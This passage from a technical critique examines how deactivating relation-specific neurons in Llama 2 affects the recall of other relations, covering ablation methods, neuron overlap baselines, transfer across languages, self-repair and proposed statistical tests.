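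Because there are so few continents, a model's accuracy at naming a landmark's continent can rise even when deactivation has damaged its knowledge. If 20 of the 50 landmarks are in Europe, a model that always answers "Europe" scores 40%, which would be an improvement if it scored lower before deactivation. This could hardly happen when the model is asked to name people's mothers, since no single name is right for more than a few people.

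Liu and colleagues could settle much of this by listing the wrong answers, since accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If interference is real, the intact 7B model should make errors such as naming a country when asked for a continent, or a chief executive when asked for a city, and those errors should disappear when the neurons are deactivated.

The researchers report another case that they connect with interference, from a side experiment on neurons for subject types instead of relations. After they zeroed 3,000 neurons for the subject type "presidents", the 13B model became more accurate on prompts about presidents, all of which ask for historical dates. The researchers suggest that the neurons held other knowledge about presidents that interfered with the answers. This is possible, because the selection method does not require a neuron to be useful for any particular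 question about a president. But the explanation is flexible, since a fall in accuracy could also have been taken as evidence that the neurons hold knowledge about presidents.

A similar effect appears in reward models, which score a chatbot's possible responses so that developers can train it towards the better ones. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models to prefer helpful responses and others to prefer harmless ones. They then zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the matching data. In the models trained to prefer harmless responses, this reduced accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average. Accuracy on helpfulness tasks rose slightly, by about one point if one averages their 17 tasks.

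That looks like interference, and Tanwar and Atanasova read it that way: the neurons for one goal often suppress the other. The results on individual tasks complicate this reading. On an easy set of everyday instructions, the harmless models picked the better response 17.8% of the time before the deactivation and 35.4% after it. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, their accuracy fell from 74.3% to 62.3%. Both tasks are choices between two responses, so guessing would give 50%, and both results moved towards that figure. The deactivation weakened the models' strong preferences, including those that were badly wrong.

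In a sense this still counts as interference, because those neurons were pushing the models towards the wrong response on the easy set. But removing them brought the models closer to guessing and revealed no hidden competence. Interference in factual recall would be more informative, because guessing never produces the name of someone's mother. If accuracy on mothers rises by more than random disruption can explain, the model must have had the right name available and something must have been suppressing it.

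### Zero ablation and mean ablation

All of these results, harmful and helpful, come from setting a neuron's output to zero. The rest of the network processes zero like any other value, not as a sign that the neuron is absent, and zero may be a value that the neuron never normally produces.

A down neuron might output 3.2 on every constellation prompt and 3.0 on every other prompt. It separates the constellation prompts perfectly, so its average precision is 1 and it goes on the list. The useful information is in the difference of 0.2. The other 3.0 is a constant that later layers adapted to during training. Setting the neuron to zero removes the difference, but it also removes the constant on every prompt, including those about rivers and continents.

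Deactivating a neuron like this would cause spillover to continent questions even though the neuron gives later layers no information about continents. Performance would suffer because deactivation puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The selection method does not rule out such neurons, because average precision does not depend on how far their outputs are from zero.

*Mean ablation*, a common alternative, replaces the neuron's output with its average over a set of prompts. If the set covers the 12 relations equally, the average in this example is about 3.02. The output then changes by 0.02 instead of 3 on a continent prompt, and loses most of the 0.2 that set it apart on a constellation prompt. If the continent relation still got worse under mean ablation, the removal of a constant could not explain it, and the case for versatility would be much stronger.

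The random control offers some reassurance, because random neurons have constants too and zeroing 3,000 of them did little. But the random neurons were spread over all the layers, and their typical outputs may have been smaller than those of the selected neurons. The worry also applies more to some neurons than to others. Many gate outputs are negative most of the time, where the Swish curve is already near zero (an output of −2 becomes about −0.24), so setting them to zero changes their hidden units only a little on ordinary prompts. Down neurons write straight into the residual stream, so zeroing one removes its full constant.

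Mean ablation has its own problems. The average depends on which prompts are chosen, and a mean over sports questions may be as unnatural for a question about stars as zero is. Mean ablation also fits awkwardly with the broad definition of a neuron that Liu and colleagues use. Zeroing either the gate or the up output silences a unit, but fixing one of them at its average does not, because the other still varies from prompt to prompt and the unit keeps passing information. Mean-ablating the unit properly would require fixing the product of the two.

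There is little direct evidence on how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters. Tanwar and Atanasova tried both on their reward models and found that the effects of mean ablation varied much more from model to model. They considered it less reliable and used zero ablation throughout. This result may not carry over to a small set of neurons in Llama 2, because they tested small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and removed a far larger share of neurons, chosen for being highly active.

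The result does show that zero ablation and mean ablation are not interchangeable. Zero ablation may be steadier because it is the cleaner measurement, or because deleting the largest activations breaks every model in much the same way, while mean ablation exposes differences in how the models use those neurons. The comparison would be easy to run on Llama 2, using the same 12 lists and the same 50 facts per relation but replacing activations with averages instead of zeros. The most useful pair to check would be constellations and continents, where a shared meaning is hardest to see and the removal of a constant would explain the damage just as well.

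## How the damage changes with the number of neurons and across languages

The pairwise results all come from deactivating 3,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues also varied that number to see how many deactivated neurons make the model fail on the target relation and how many make it start failing on others too. They report using ten values but list nine: 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000. Each set consists of the top neurons in the same ranking, so a larger set contains all the smaller ones. The largest set makes up 6% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model and 3.8% in the 13B model.

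### From 10 to 50,000 neurons

In the 7B model, most relations lose much of their accuracy once 3,000 or 10,000 of their own neurons are deactivated. The average accuracy on the other 11 relations stays roughly stable until about the same point and then declines. Liu and colleagues take this as support for deactivating 3,000 neurons, which is enough to hurt most target relations but hardly changes the average accuracy on the others.

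That average can hide a large drop in a single relation. If deactivating the sport neurons lowered the position relation's score by 44 percentage points and did not affect the other ten relations, the average would fall by only four points. The researchers also plotted each relation separately and report that the effects on other relations become clearly noticeable only between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons. Past that point, the decline is clearest for close relations such as sport and position.

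If related relations share neurons, as the versatility hypothesis holds, deactivating one relation's neurons should hurt closely related relations before distant ones. All relations should decline together if deactivating too many neurons simply breaks the model. The results for sport and position fit the versatility hypothesis, while those for headquarters look like general breakdown. Deactivating 50,000 headquarters neurons brings the accuracy of all 12 relations close to zero, and no other relation's neurons do this. Liu and colleagues suggest that this set includes neurons the model needs to generate text at all. They could test this by having the damaged model continue ordinary sentences.

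Spillover from deactivating many neurons is weak evidence for versatility, even when the model keeps working. Neurons further down the ranking distinguish the target relation from others less well, often because they also respond to other relations. A set of 50,000 would also contain about 180 of another relation's top 3,000 by chance. Almost any account of how the model stores facts would therefore predict some decline on other relations.

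Comparing these results with the effect of deactivating random neurons would help, but Liu and colleagues report that control only for 3,000 neurons. They note that performance on other relations seldom falls to near zero even at 50,000 neurons, and take this as a sign that the neurons are highly specific. If deactivating 50,000 random neurons also leaves performance on most relations well above zero, the result mainly shows that Llama 2 can tolerate a lot of damage. If it lowers performance on every relation, versatility isn't needed to explain the decline in other relations.

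Deactivating fewer neurons is more informative, because general damage is much less likely. Deactivating only 50 neurons, or 0.006% of the total, reduces accuracy on constellations from about 80% (40 correct answers) to 50% (25). Even if 17 correct answers became wrong and two wrong answers became correct, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Accuracy on the instrument relation declines similarly.

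Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer distinct answers may depend on fewer neurons. But there are 88 constellations and at most seven continents, so the continent relation should be even more fragile, and they don't single it out. Another possible explanation is that star names often contain a form of the answer. "Persei" in "50 Persei E" is the Latin genitive of "Perseus", so the model only has to recognize that the answer should be a constellation and convert the word. A few neurons that respond to the word "constellation" might be enough for that recognition. This can't explain the instrument relation, since the name Anson Funderburgh gives no clue that he plays guitar.

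At the other extreme, the 7B model still has about 20% accuracy on the occupation relation with 50,000 neurons deactivated. In the 13B model, the curves for occupations and products level off, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized these facts well. But, as with continents, a badly damaged model could also reach 20% by giving the same common answer every time.

For products, the relation may be too broad. Hirlimann and colleagues got much stronger results when they targeted only the companies behind cars. If the model handles cars differently from other products, one ranking for all products may miss many of the neurons that matter for each kind. A flat curve would then result from grouping the facts badly, and wouldn't show that they are robust.

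### Facts that fail only when both groups are off

The model can sometimes recall a fact with the top 1,000 neurons deactivated but not with the top 3,000. The extra 2,000 may include neurons that are essential for recalling the fact, or the model may be able to lose either group but not both. To find out which, Liu and colleagues took the prompts for which this happened in the 7B model and deactivated only the extra 2,000 neurons.

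| Relation tested | Prompts that survive 1,000 but fail at 3,000 | Of these, fail when only the extra 2,000 are off |
|---|---|---|
| Sport position | 20 | 11 |
| Constellation | 14 | 0 |
| Chief executive | 11 | 2 |
| Product company | 9 | 2 |
| Occupation | 8 | 1 |
| Sport | 8 | 0 |
| Mother | 7 | 5 |
| Father | 6 | 2 |
| Continent | 6 | 2 |
| Country | 6 | 0 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 0 |
| Instrument | 3 | 0 |

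Of the 103 prompts, 25 fail when only the extra 2,000 neurons are deactivated. The other 78 fail only when both groups are deactivated, which Liu and colleagues see as support for neuron cumulativity.

The position and mother relations account for 16 of the 25 failures. For these prompts, the model depends on some of the 2,000 lower-ranked neurons even when the top 1,000 are active, so a neuron's rank is a poor guide to its importance.

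None of the 14 constellation prompts fail. The model had already answered them correctly with the top 1,000 neurons deactivated, including the 50 whose deactivation reduced the relation's correct answers by 15, so they are probably among the harder prompts to disrupt. Three instrument prompts are too few to support a conclusion. The 20 position prompts may cover as few as ten athletes, because that relation has two templates.

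### Addition, backups and counterweights

The 78 prompts that fail only when both groups are off could reflect redundancy, or the two groups' separate effects could simply add up. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points in the model's internal scores, and that deactivating the top 1,000 neurons cuts this lead by 2 points and deactivating the next 2,000 cuts it by 1.5. The model would still answer correctly with either group off but fail with both off, even though neither group makes up for the loss of the other.

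Liu and colleagues connect cumulativity with *self-repair*, in which other parts of a model make up for some of the damage when researchers remove a component. If self-repair is at work, deactivating the two groups of neurons together should do more damage to the right answer than the sum of the damage from deactivating each group alone.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe how backup attention heads compensate for removed ones in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name, but removing them lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three main heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

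Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the backups, usually thought to be dormant until something fails, are better understood as counterweights. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and gradually changed the signal from these neurons. Of 81 units later in the models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of these (52) were counterweights, which push against the main signal in the intact model and push less as it weakens. On this account, the weaker opposition offsets part of the damage without any dormant unit having to switch on.

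Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 task with the names, where seven of the ten heads they could reach behaved as counterweights. Their account and the dormant-backup account are therefore rival explanations of the same circuit, with different implications for cumulativity. Proportional compensation reduces small and large losses by the same fraction, so a fact would fail when the right answer's lead ran out, as in the addition example. With true backups, removing the second group could do much more damage after the first was gone. Liu and colleagues could distinguish the two accounts by measuring the right answer's lead with the top 1,000 neurons off, with the next 2,000 off and with all 3,000 off.

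The counterweight study also shows why the number of neurons zeroed is a poor measure of dose. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale on which +1 is a neuron's normal output, −1 is its output on a matching prompt of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. The down neuron in the earlier example outputs 3.2 on constellation prompts and 3.0 on others, so zeroing it on a constellation prompt is a dose of −31, far outside the range of −1 to +1 in which the proportional rule holds. Zeroing one such neuron could do more damage than zeroing many whose output is usually close to zero.

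### Which facts survive

Deactivating 3,000 neurons doesn't make the model fail on every fact in a relation. Liu and colleagues suspected that the facts it still got right had appeared more often in its training data. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so they used Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object of each fact.

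The surviving facts were more frequent on average in nine of 12 relations for the 7B model and in nine of 11 for the 13B model, which had no surviving country facts to compare. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each relation's difference, gave a p-value of 0.11 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 13B model.

This is weaker than a test on hundreds of facts, since each relation counts as one data point. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, gives p-values of 0.15 and 0.07. The two results also use the same test facts.

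Averages of document counts can also mislead. If nine surviving facts appear in 100 documents each and a tenth appears in 100,000, the average is 10,090, even if the other nine are no more common than facts that failed. Comparing medians within each relation would reduce this problem.

Common answers could also create the pattern, even if the model doesn't remember those facts better. More documents mention an athlete together with "soccer" than with "curling", partly because "soccer" is a more common word. A damaged model is probably also more likely to guess "soccer". Comparing only athletes who play the same sport would remove this effect.

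If frequency does matter, that would fit the addition example, because the right answer to a familiar question would start with a bigger lead. It would also support the suspicion that many different deactivations hurt some relations, such as the mother relation in the 13B model, because the model learned their facts only weakly.

### The same neurons in other languages

The versatility hypothesis also applies across languages. Liu and colleagues translated their test prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then deactivated the 3,000 neurons they had found for each relation with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all languages, and many relations in the 13B model showed the same effect.

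They attribute this to the model translating questions into a shared, mostly English representation before working out the answer. Tezuka and Inoue (2025) describe the same framework in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, where early layers convert the input into this shared form, middle layers do the reasoning, and the last layers convert the result back into the original language. Most relation-specific neurons are in the middle layers, so deactivating them should affect every language that passes through the shared form.

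If this is right, a neuron for the father relation handles that relation in both English and French. This is a different kind of versatility from that of a neuron that handles both sports and constellations, so transfer between languages doesn't help explain why deactivating the neurons for one relation damages another.

Shared spelling may also partly explain the German, Spanish and French results. The names "Ronald Reagan" and "Jack Reagan" are the same in all of these languages, and the English and French constellation prompts both contain the word "constellation". A neuron that responds to that word would also respond to the French prompt, even if it represented nothing more abstract.

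Chinese and Japanese would be a better test because they use different scripts, but Llama 2's initial accuracy in them is too low. For the European languages, the researchers rewrote prompts until the 7B model reached at least 30% accuracy on each relation. They tried many templates in Chinese and Japanese but couldn't reach that level for some relations. A model that starts at 10% accuracy has only five correct answers, and losing all five would still give a p-value of 0.06.

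The rewritten prompts also make it harder to compare languages. The German continent prompt gives "Europa" and "Afrika" as example answers, so a damaged model could copy "Europa" and be right about the Elbe. This would make the German relation look less affected than it is. The researchers also don't report a random-neuron control for the translated prompts, and deactivating random neurons might do more damage in a language the model handles badly.

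The clearest exception to transfer is the country relation in the 13B model. Deactivating its neurons reduces accuracy to zero in English but not in German. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model handles some relations in a language-specific way. The prompts' wording could also explain the difference, because the English prompt ends in "is in the country of? Answer:" while the German one asks which country the landmark is in and then starts the answer with "Es liegt in" ("It is in"). Testing an English prompt with the German structure would show whether the language or the wording is responsible. Since the model can still retrieve some of these facts in German, its failure in English doesn't mean that they are gone.

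Some experiments activate neurons instead of deactivating them. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that doing this to neurons found with Spanish text made a late training checkpoint of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, produce much more English than Spanish. This is hard to explain if the neurons encode only Spanish. But English is one of the most common languages in BLOOM's training data, so part of the effect may be a general preference for English.

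How far the results extend probably depends on the languages and the model. *Language Arithmetics*, by Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, examines language-specific neurons for 21 languages in newer models. It finds that related languages share some of these neurons, while languages with non-Latin scripts have more specialized ones. Good transfer from English to German is therefore weak evidence of good transfer to Japanese. But *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) finds a higher proportion of shared neurons in newer models and in those with better multilingual scores. A newer model that answers well in Chinese and Japanese might show more transfer than Llama 2, and its higher starting accuracy would make any drop easier to measure.

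## Whether shared neurons or similar meaning predict the damage

If some neurons serve several relations, it should be possible to predict which other relations will suffer when the neurons listed for one relation are switched off. One possible predictor is neuron overlap, the number of neurons that appear on both relations' lists. Another is semantic closeness, how similar the two relations are in meaning. Similar relations might well share neurons, but the two measures can differ because overlap depends on the trained model, while the meanings of "father of" and "mother of" are the same in every model. Two relations can therefore be close in meaning but share few neurons, or the reverse.

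### How many neurons two relations share

In the 7B model, Liu and colleagues found that the father and mother lists share 2,053 neurons, or 68% of each list. The occupation and playing position lists share 297, about 10% of each.

To judge these numbers, one needs to know how many neurons two unrelated lists would share. If both lists were random draws from the 835,584 feed-forward neurons, the expected overlap would be

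$$\frac{3000 \times 3000}{835{,}584} \approx 10.8$$

with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a count above 20 would be rare. The 297 shared neurons are about 28 times the expected number, and the 2,053 are about 190 times. In the 13B model, which has more neurons, the expected number is about 7.

This baseline is too low, though, because the lists are not spread evenly over the network. Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers, and two lists that crowd into the same layers will collide more often even if they have nothing else in common. If relation $a$ has $a_l$ neurons in layer $l$, relation $b$ has $b_l$, and the layer has $N_l$ neurons in total, the expected overlap is

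$$\sum_l \frac{a_l\, b_l}{N_l}$$

If both lists were spread evenly over the same eight of the 32 layers, the expected overlap would be 43 instead of 11. If all the neurons also came from the gate projection, it would be 102. Even this extreme case leaves 297 unexplained, but a pair with 40 or 50 shared neurons might overlap only because both lists are concentrated in the same parts of the network.

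A neuron's output also has to vary with the content of the prompt for the neuron to get onto any list. Neurons with nearly constant or random output will score poorly for all 12 relations, so the pool of candidates is smaller than the number of neurons in the layer. Comparing 297 with the counts for the other pairs of relations would therefore be more informative than comparing it with a random draw.

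The father and mother lists, each of 3,000 neurons, share 2,053, so at least one of them must be a poor list for its own relation. Each relation's prompts are among the negative examples for the other, so no neuron can score close to 1 for both. A neuron that responds equally to both kinds of prompt scores about 0.73 for each, and one that consistently responds more strongly to father prompts scores higher for fathers but lower for mothers. The model must therefore have had too few neurons that single out fathers, or too few that single out mothers, to fill a list.

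Switching off the father neurons also switched off two-thirds of the mother relation's own neurons, so the resulting damage to the mother relation is hardly spillover in the usual sense.

The overlaps are very different in the 13B model, where many of the relations that involve a location, including headquarters, country and constellation, share large numbers of neurons. This surprised Liu and colleagues, since both models learned from the same data. Because overlap counts vary between trained models, one can't use the count for a pair of relations in one model to predict damage in another.

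### Shared people and shared answers

Two relations could share neurons because the same people or places appear in both sets of prompts. To check this, Liu and colleagues counted the subjects and the objects that each pair of relations has in common. They did this for the selection prompts for both models and for the held-out test facts.

In the selection prompts, only the father and mother relations share many subjects, and no pair of relations shares many objects. In the test facts, father and mother share one subject, and no other pair shares a subject or an object. The researchers conclude that shared entities do not confound their experiments.

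For most pairs this is reasonable, but the check only finds identical names in the same role, subject with subject or object with object. For example, Chrysler is the answer to a question about the Jeep Grand Cherokee. If it were also the subject of a question about a company's headquarters, neither count would register the overlap. The effect is probably small, since the product prompt doesn't contain the word "Chrysler", but the model may well represent the company internally before it answers.

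The check also does not account for entities of the same kind. The chief-executive and headquarters relations share many neurons but hardly any companies, and Liu and colleagues point out that both relations start from a company. The chief-executive and father relations also share many neurons, and the answers to both are people's names.

The researchers suggest that the large overlap between the father and mother neurons may be due to the celebrities the two relations share. But the relations are also close in meaning and their prompts differ by a single word, so we cannot tell from this pair which of the three causes is responsible. To test the researchers' explanation, one could select the father neurons with one half of the celebrities and the mother neurons with the other half. If the overlap stayed near 2,053 neurons, the shared celebrities would not be the cause, which would be consistent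 with what *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reports about entanglement between relations in general.

### Overlap as a predictor

The best evidence that shared neurons predict the damage comes from comparing the two models. Deactivating the country neurons hurts several other location relations only in the 13B model, where these relations also share far more neurons. The relations mean the same thing in both models, so similar meaning can't explain the difference, but shared neurons can. However, this evidence comes from only one cluster of relations, and the researchers noticed the match after seeing the results.

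Against this stands the pair of chief executives and headquarters. In the 7B model, the two lists overlap extensively, but deactivating the chief-executive neurons makes the model slightly better at naming headquarters. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that high overlap "does not necessarily imply a high level of mutual interference". (By "interference" they must mean any effect of one relation's neurons on the other here, not only an improvement.)

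The number of shared neurons also doesn't explain one-way damage, such as that from sport to position, because it is the same in both directions. The percentage of shared neurons is the same too, since every list contains 3,000 neurons.

Shared neurons could still explain one-way damage if they matter more to one relation than to the other. Suppose that sport and position shared 300 neurons, which were the 300 most important for naming a position but among the least important for naming a sport. Switching off the neurons for either relation would remove all 300, but only the position relation would suffer much. A plain count of shared neurons misses this difference, so the count would need to be weighted by how much each relation depends on them.

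The experiments with different numbers of neurons give a rough idea of that dependence. Most relations in the 7B model lose much of their accuracy only when 3,000 or more of their own neurons are off. If switching off the occupation list removes 297 of the position relation's neurons, this alone should do little damage, unless those 297 are especially important. The constellation relation, however, loses a large part of its accuracy when its top 50 neurons are off. If overlap were the main cause of spillover, the constellation relation should be among those most easily damaged by other lists, at least by lists that include some of those 50. For the 7B model, Liu and colleagues mention that switching off the constellation neurons damages another relation, but they do not mention other lists damaging the constellation relation.

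Overlap can also miss neurons that matter to both relations, because a neuron slightly more active for "which sport" than for "which position" may appear only on the sport list.

A more direct experiment would split the sport list in two. One run would deactivate only the neurons that are also on the position list, and another would deactivate only the rest. As a control, a third run would deactivate as many neurons as the first, chosen at random from the rest of the sport list and matched by layer and projection. If the shared neurons caused most of the damage to the position relation, that would be good evidence for versatility. If the other neurons caused it, the overlap count would be the wrong measure, though the position relation might still depend on neurons that the ranking assigned to sport. Liu and colleagues' preprint does not include this experiment, although it would need only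 the lists they already have.

### Similar meaning as a predictor

Liu and colleagues used their own judgement to call some pairs "closely" related and others "loosely" or "less" related. Their preprint contains no similarity score for the pairs and no correlation between similarity and damage. The abstract of the version they published at EMNLP still refers to "closely related as well as less related relations" and gives no measure of closeness.

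There is therefore no coefficient to report, only a set of examples:

| Neurons deactivated | Relation tested | Closeness, by judgement | Effect on the tested relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Mother | Close | Loss |
| Sport | Position | Close | Large loss in both models |
| Position | Sport | Close | No similar loss |
| Chief executive | Headquarters | Close | Small gain in both models |
| Country | Continent | Close | Gain in the 7B model, loss in the 13B model |
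| Constellation | Continent | Loose | Loss in both models |
| Five different relations | Mother | Mostly loose | Gains in the 7B model |

For the 7B model, the table has five results for close pairs: two losses, two gains and one without a comparable effect. The researchers picked out these pairs as interesting, so the counts are not a success rate, but they do show that close relations don't always damage each other. If the effect of the constellation neurons on the continent relation is real, distance in meaning doesn't always protect a relation either.

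The labels are also flexible. Constellations and continents count as loosely related because both have to do with location, but someone who had seen no effect might have called them unrelated. Almost any two of the 12 relations have something in common. Musical instruments and sports are both things people play, chief executives and fathers are both people, and a landmark's country and a company's headquarters are both places. If one looks for the common element only after seeing the damage, one can explain every loss by similarity in meaning, but this doesn't help predict which relations will be harmed.

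Relations can be similar in several ways, which is part of the difficulty. Chief executive and headquarters both have companies as subjects, but one answer is a person and the other is a place. Chief executive and father have different kinds of subject, but both answers are people. Country and continent have the same kind of subject and both answers are places, and a landmark's country usually determines its continent. A single scale from "close" to "loose" combines these kinds of similarity, even though they might have different effects.

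### What an adequate test would look like

The test first needs a similarity score for each pair of relations that doesn't depend on the deactivation results. For example, people who haven't seen the results could rate the 66 pairs, or a separate language model could turn a short description of each relation into a vector, and the score would be how similar the two vectors are. Whoever runs the test should choose the score before looking at the damage, because if they try several, one will probably correlate with the damage by chance.

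Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of relations $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ for the loss on relation $i$ when the neurons for relation $j$ are off. A rank correlation asks whether the pairs with higher similarity also tend to have larger losses, without assuming that the relationship is a straight line:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(s_{ij}),\ \mathrm{rank}(d_{ij})\big)$$

over all 132 ordered pairs with $i \neq j$. Using ordered pairs keeps the damage from sport to position separate from the damage in the other direction. If the similarity score is the same in both directions, it cannot predict the difference between them, so one-way effects will limit how high $\rho$ can get.

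The 132 pairs aren't independent, because each relation takes part in 22 of them. If they were, a correlation of about 0.17 would be significant at the 5% level. In the 13B model, the mother relation is sensitive to the deactivation of many other lists. If the raters also happened to judge "mother of" as similar to many other relations, this one relation could produce a correlation by itself.

A permutation test deals with this problem. One keeps the grid of losses as it is and shuffles the names of the 12 relations in the grid of similarities, so that the scores for "mother of" might now belong to "sport". All of a relation's scores move together. One then computes the correlation again and repeats this, say, $N = 9{,}999$ times. The p-value is

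$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\rho_{\text{shuffled}} \geq \rho\}}{1 + N}$$

where the numerator counts the shuffles that did at least as well as the real names. Since a fragile relation stays fragile in every shuffle, it no longer counts as many separate pieces of evidence.

Subtracting each tested relation's average loss and each list's average effect beforehand would also help. Otherwise, relations that are generally fragile and lists that are generally destructive would add a lot of variation unrelated to similarity.

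It also matters whether similarity is expected to predict losses or just large changes in either direction. Chief executive and headquarters are close, as are father and mother, but the first pair shows a gain and the second a loss. If close relations affect each other strongly in both directions, the gains and losses could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. A second correlation, between similarity and the size of the change regardless of sign, would detect this. The two results would mean different things, since versatility predicts losses and only interference predicts gains.

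The same procedure works for overlap, with the number of shared neurons in place of $s_{ij}$. To compare the two predictors, one can put both into a single regression on the ranks, preferably with a measure of how similar the prompts' wording is. The prompts for instruments and sports, "plays the instrument of?" and "plays the sport of?", have almost the same wording, and this might matter more than their meaning.

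Comparing the 7B and 13B models would also test the effect of overlap while holding meaning fixed. The test would correlate, across all ordered pairs of relations, the change in accuracy drop between the two models with the change in the number of shared neurons. The relations mean the same thing in both models, so any effect of similarity that is the same in both cancels out. This would extend the observation about location relations to all the pairs. It needs no new runs, because Liu and colleagues report the overlap counts and accuracy drops for both models. Shuffling the relation names would again give the p-value.

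With only 12 relations, any of these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Larger test sets would reduce the noise in each loss but wouldn't add relations. The original dataset has 25 relations, which would give 600 ordered pairs. Many of the additional relations have too few facts for the current selection procedure, so someone would have to collect more facts.

### Similar classes in an image classifier

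Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, ran an experiment much closer to this design, but on images. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. These classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. For example, maple trees and oak trees are in the same superclass, and dolphins are in a different one. This grouping existed before the experiment, so the researchers could not adjust it to fit their results.

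Kwon and colleagues removed one class at a time from the trained network and measured how much accuracy each of the others lost. Classes in the same superclass as the removed class lost 0.80 percentage points on average, and the rest lost almost nothing. Within a superclass, the loss rose with the cosine similarity between the average inputs of the two classes, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Kwon and colleagues describe this relationship as smooth and monotonic but give no correlation coefficient.

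The effect is very small. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the average loss is less than one image, while accuracy on the removed class fell to near zero. The effect shows only in the average over the 400 ordered pairs of classes within superclasses. In the Llama 2 experiments, one answer out of 50 is worth 2 percentage points, so a loss this small could not show up in any single pair.

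The small loss is partly a result of how the method works. Kwon and colleagues do not set neurons to zero. They edit the weights of each layer, using

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\, W\,\Sigma^{+}(\Sigma^{+} + \Sigma^{-})^{\dagger}$$

$\Sigma^{+}$ describes the directions in which the layer's inputs lie when the network processes the class to be removed, and $\Sigma^{-}$ does the same for all the other classes. The dagger means a pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inversion that works even when some directions are unused, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

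When $\alpha = 1$, the formula removes from each direction the share that belongs to the target class. A direction that only maple trees use disappears completely, one that five kinds of tree use equally loses a fifth of its weight, and one that all 100 classes use equally loses a hundredth. Zeroing a neuron that five relations use equally is much less selective, because all five lose the whole neuron. Deactivating 3,000 neurons in Llama 2 could therefore do far more damage to other relations, even if similar categories shared components to the same degree in both networks.

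The link between similarity and damage also follows partly from the formula. If oak trees produce inputs in nearly the same directions as maple trees, an edit that weakens those directions has to affect oaks more than dolphins. Kwon and colleagues derived the gradual increase from the formula's structure, then checked it. The steady rise with cosine similarity is therefore good evidence that the method behaves as intended, but weaker evidence about how networks in general respond to damage. The comparison between superclasses is less circular because the grouping does not come from the network's own inputs.

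A language model may not show the same pattern for other reasons too. Maples and oaks are similar in both kind and appearance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from that of appearance. A language model reads the names of relations and subjects, and two relations with similar meanings may use quite different words. An image classifier also has to choose one class for each picture. Once it can no longer answer "maple", it may correctly label some oaks it used to mistake for maples, which would hide part of the damage. The continent and constellation relations aren't competing answers in this way, because each question asks for only one of them.

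Kwon and colleagues tested their method on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using a benchmark of invented facts called TOFU. After they removed a tenth of the training material, the model kept 86% of its original score on general knowledge and the facts it was supposed to retain. A model that had never seen the removed material reached 99% of that score. When the researchers used the same edit strength in every layer, the edited model kept only 79%. The edit therefore noticeably damaged knowledge outside its target, but the researchers did not break this damage down by similarity, so even for this method it is still unknown whether the facts most like the removed ones suffered most.

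## Explanations: shared concepts, prior steps, limited capacity and shared wording

Neither overlap nor similar meaning reliably predicts the damage, so it is unclear why turning off one relation's neurons changes the answers for another. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: two relations may share a concept, the model may have to work out one fact before another, or it may have too few neurons to keep all relations separate. All three are conjectures, and the researchers ran a dedicated experiment only for shared concepts.

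The selected neurons may also respond to words that two prompts share, or to the kind of answer both prompts require. The study's design raises this possibility, but the researchers don't propose it as a cause of the damage. Different pairs of relations may also need different explanations.

### Shared concepts

The model may have neurons for an idea broader than any one relation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the father and mother relations share the concept of an immediate parental relationship, and that the relations about constellations and continents share an abstract notion of location. They also describe the headquarters and country relations as being about location.

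If this explanation is right, turning off the neurons for one relation should hurt every other relation that uses the same concept, and the harm should usually go both ways, though not always equally. Turning off the country neurons in the 13B model comes close to this pattern, but turning off the constellation neurons has no reported effect on location relations other than continents.

Some support comes from work on a different part of the problem. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied linear decoders, which are simple formulas that predict the answer from the model's internal vector for the subject. For a relation $R$ and a subject vector $v_S$, the decoder is

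$$f_R(v_S) = W_R v_S + b_R$$

where the researchers fit the matrix $W_R$ and the vector $b_R$ to known facts. They then applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Most decoders did best on their own relation, but several got more than 70% of the answers right on another one. The decoders for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were partly interchangeable, for example. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, and not individual relations.

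The fact that a decoder fitted to one relation can work for another makes it more plausible that a language model reuses concepts across relations. But researchers fit decoders from outside the model, so one could work for two relations even if the model handles them with different neurons. Testing decoders this way also can't reveal a shared concept of parenthood, because a decoder that correctly names someone's father is wrong about the mother. Some of the overlap has nothing to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the base adjective.

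### Neurons for companies, cities and stars

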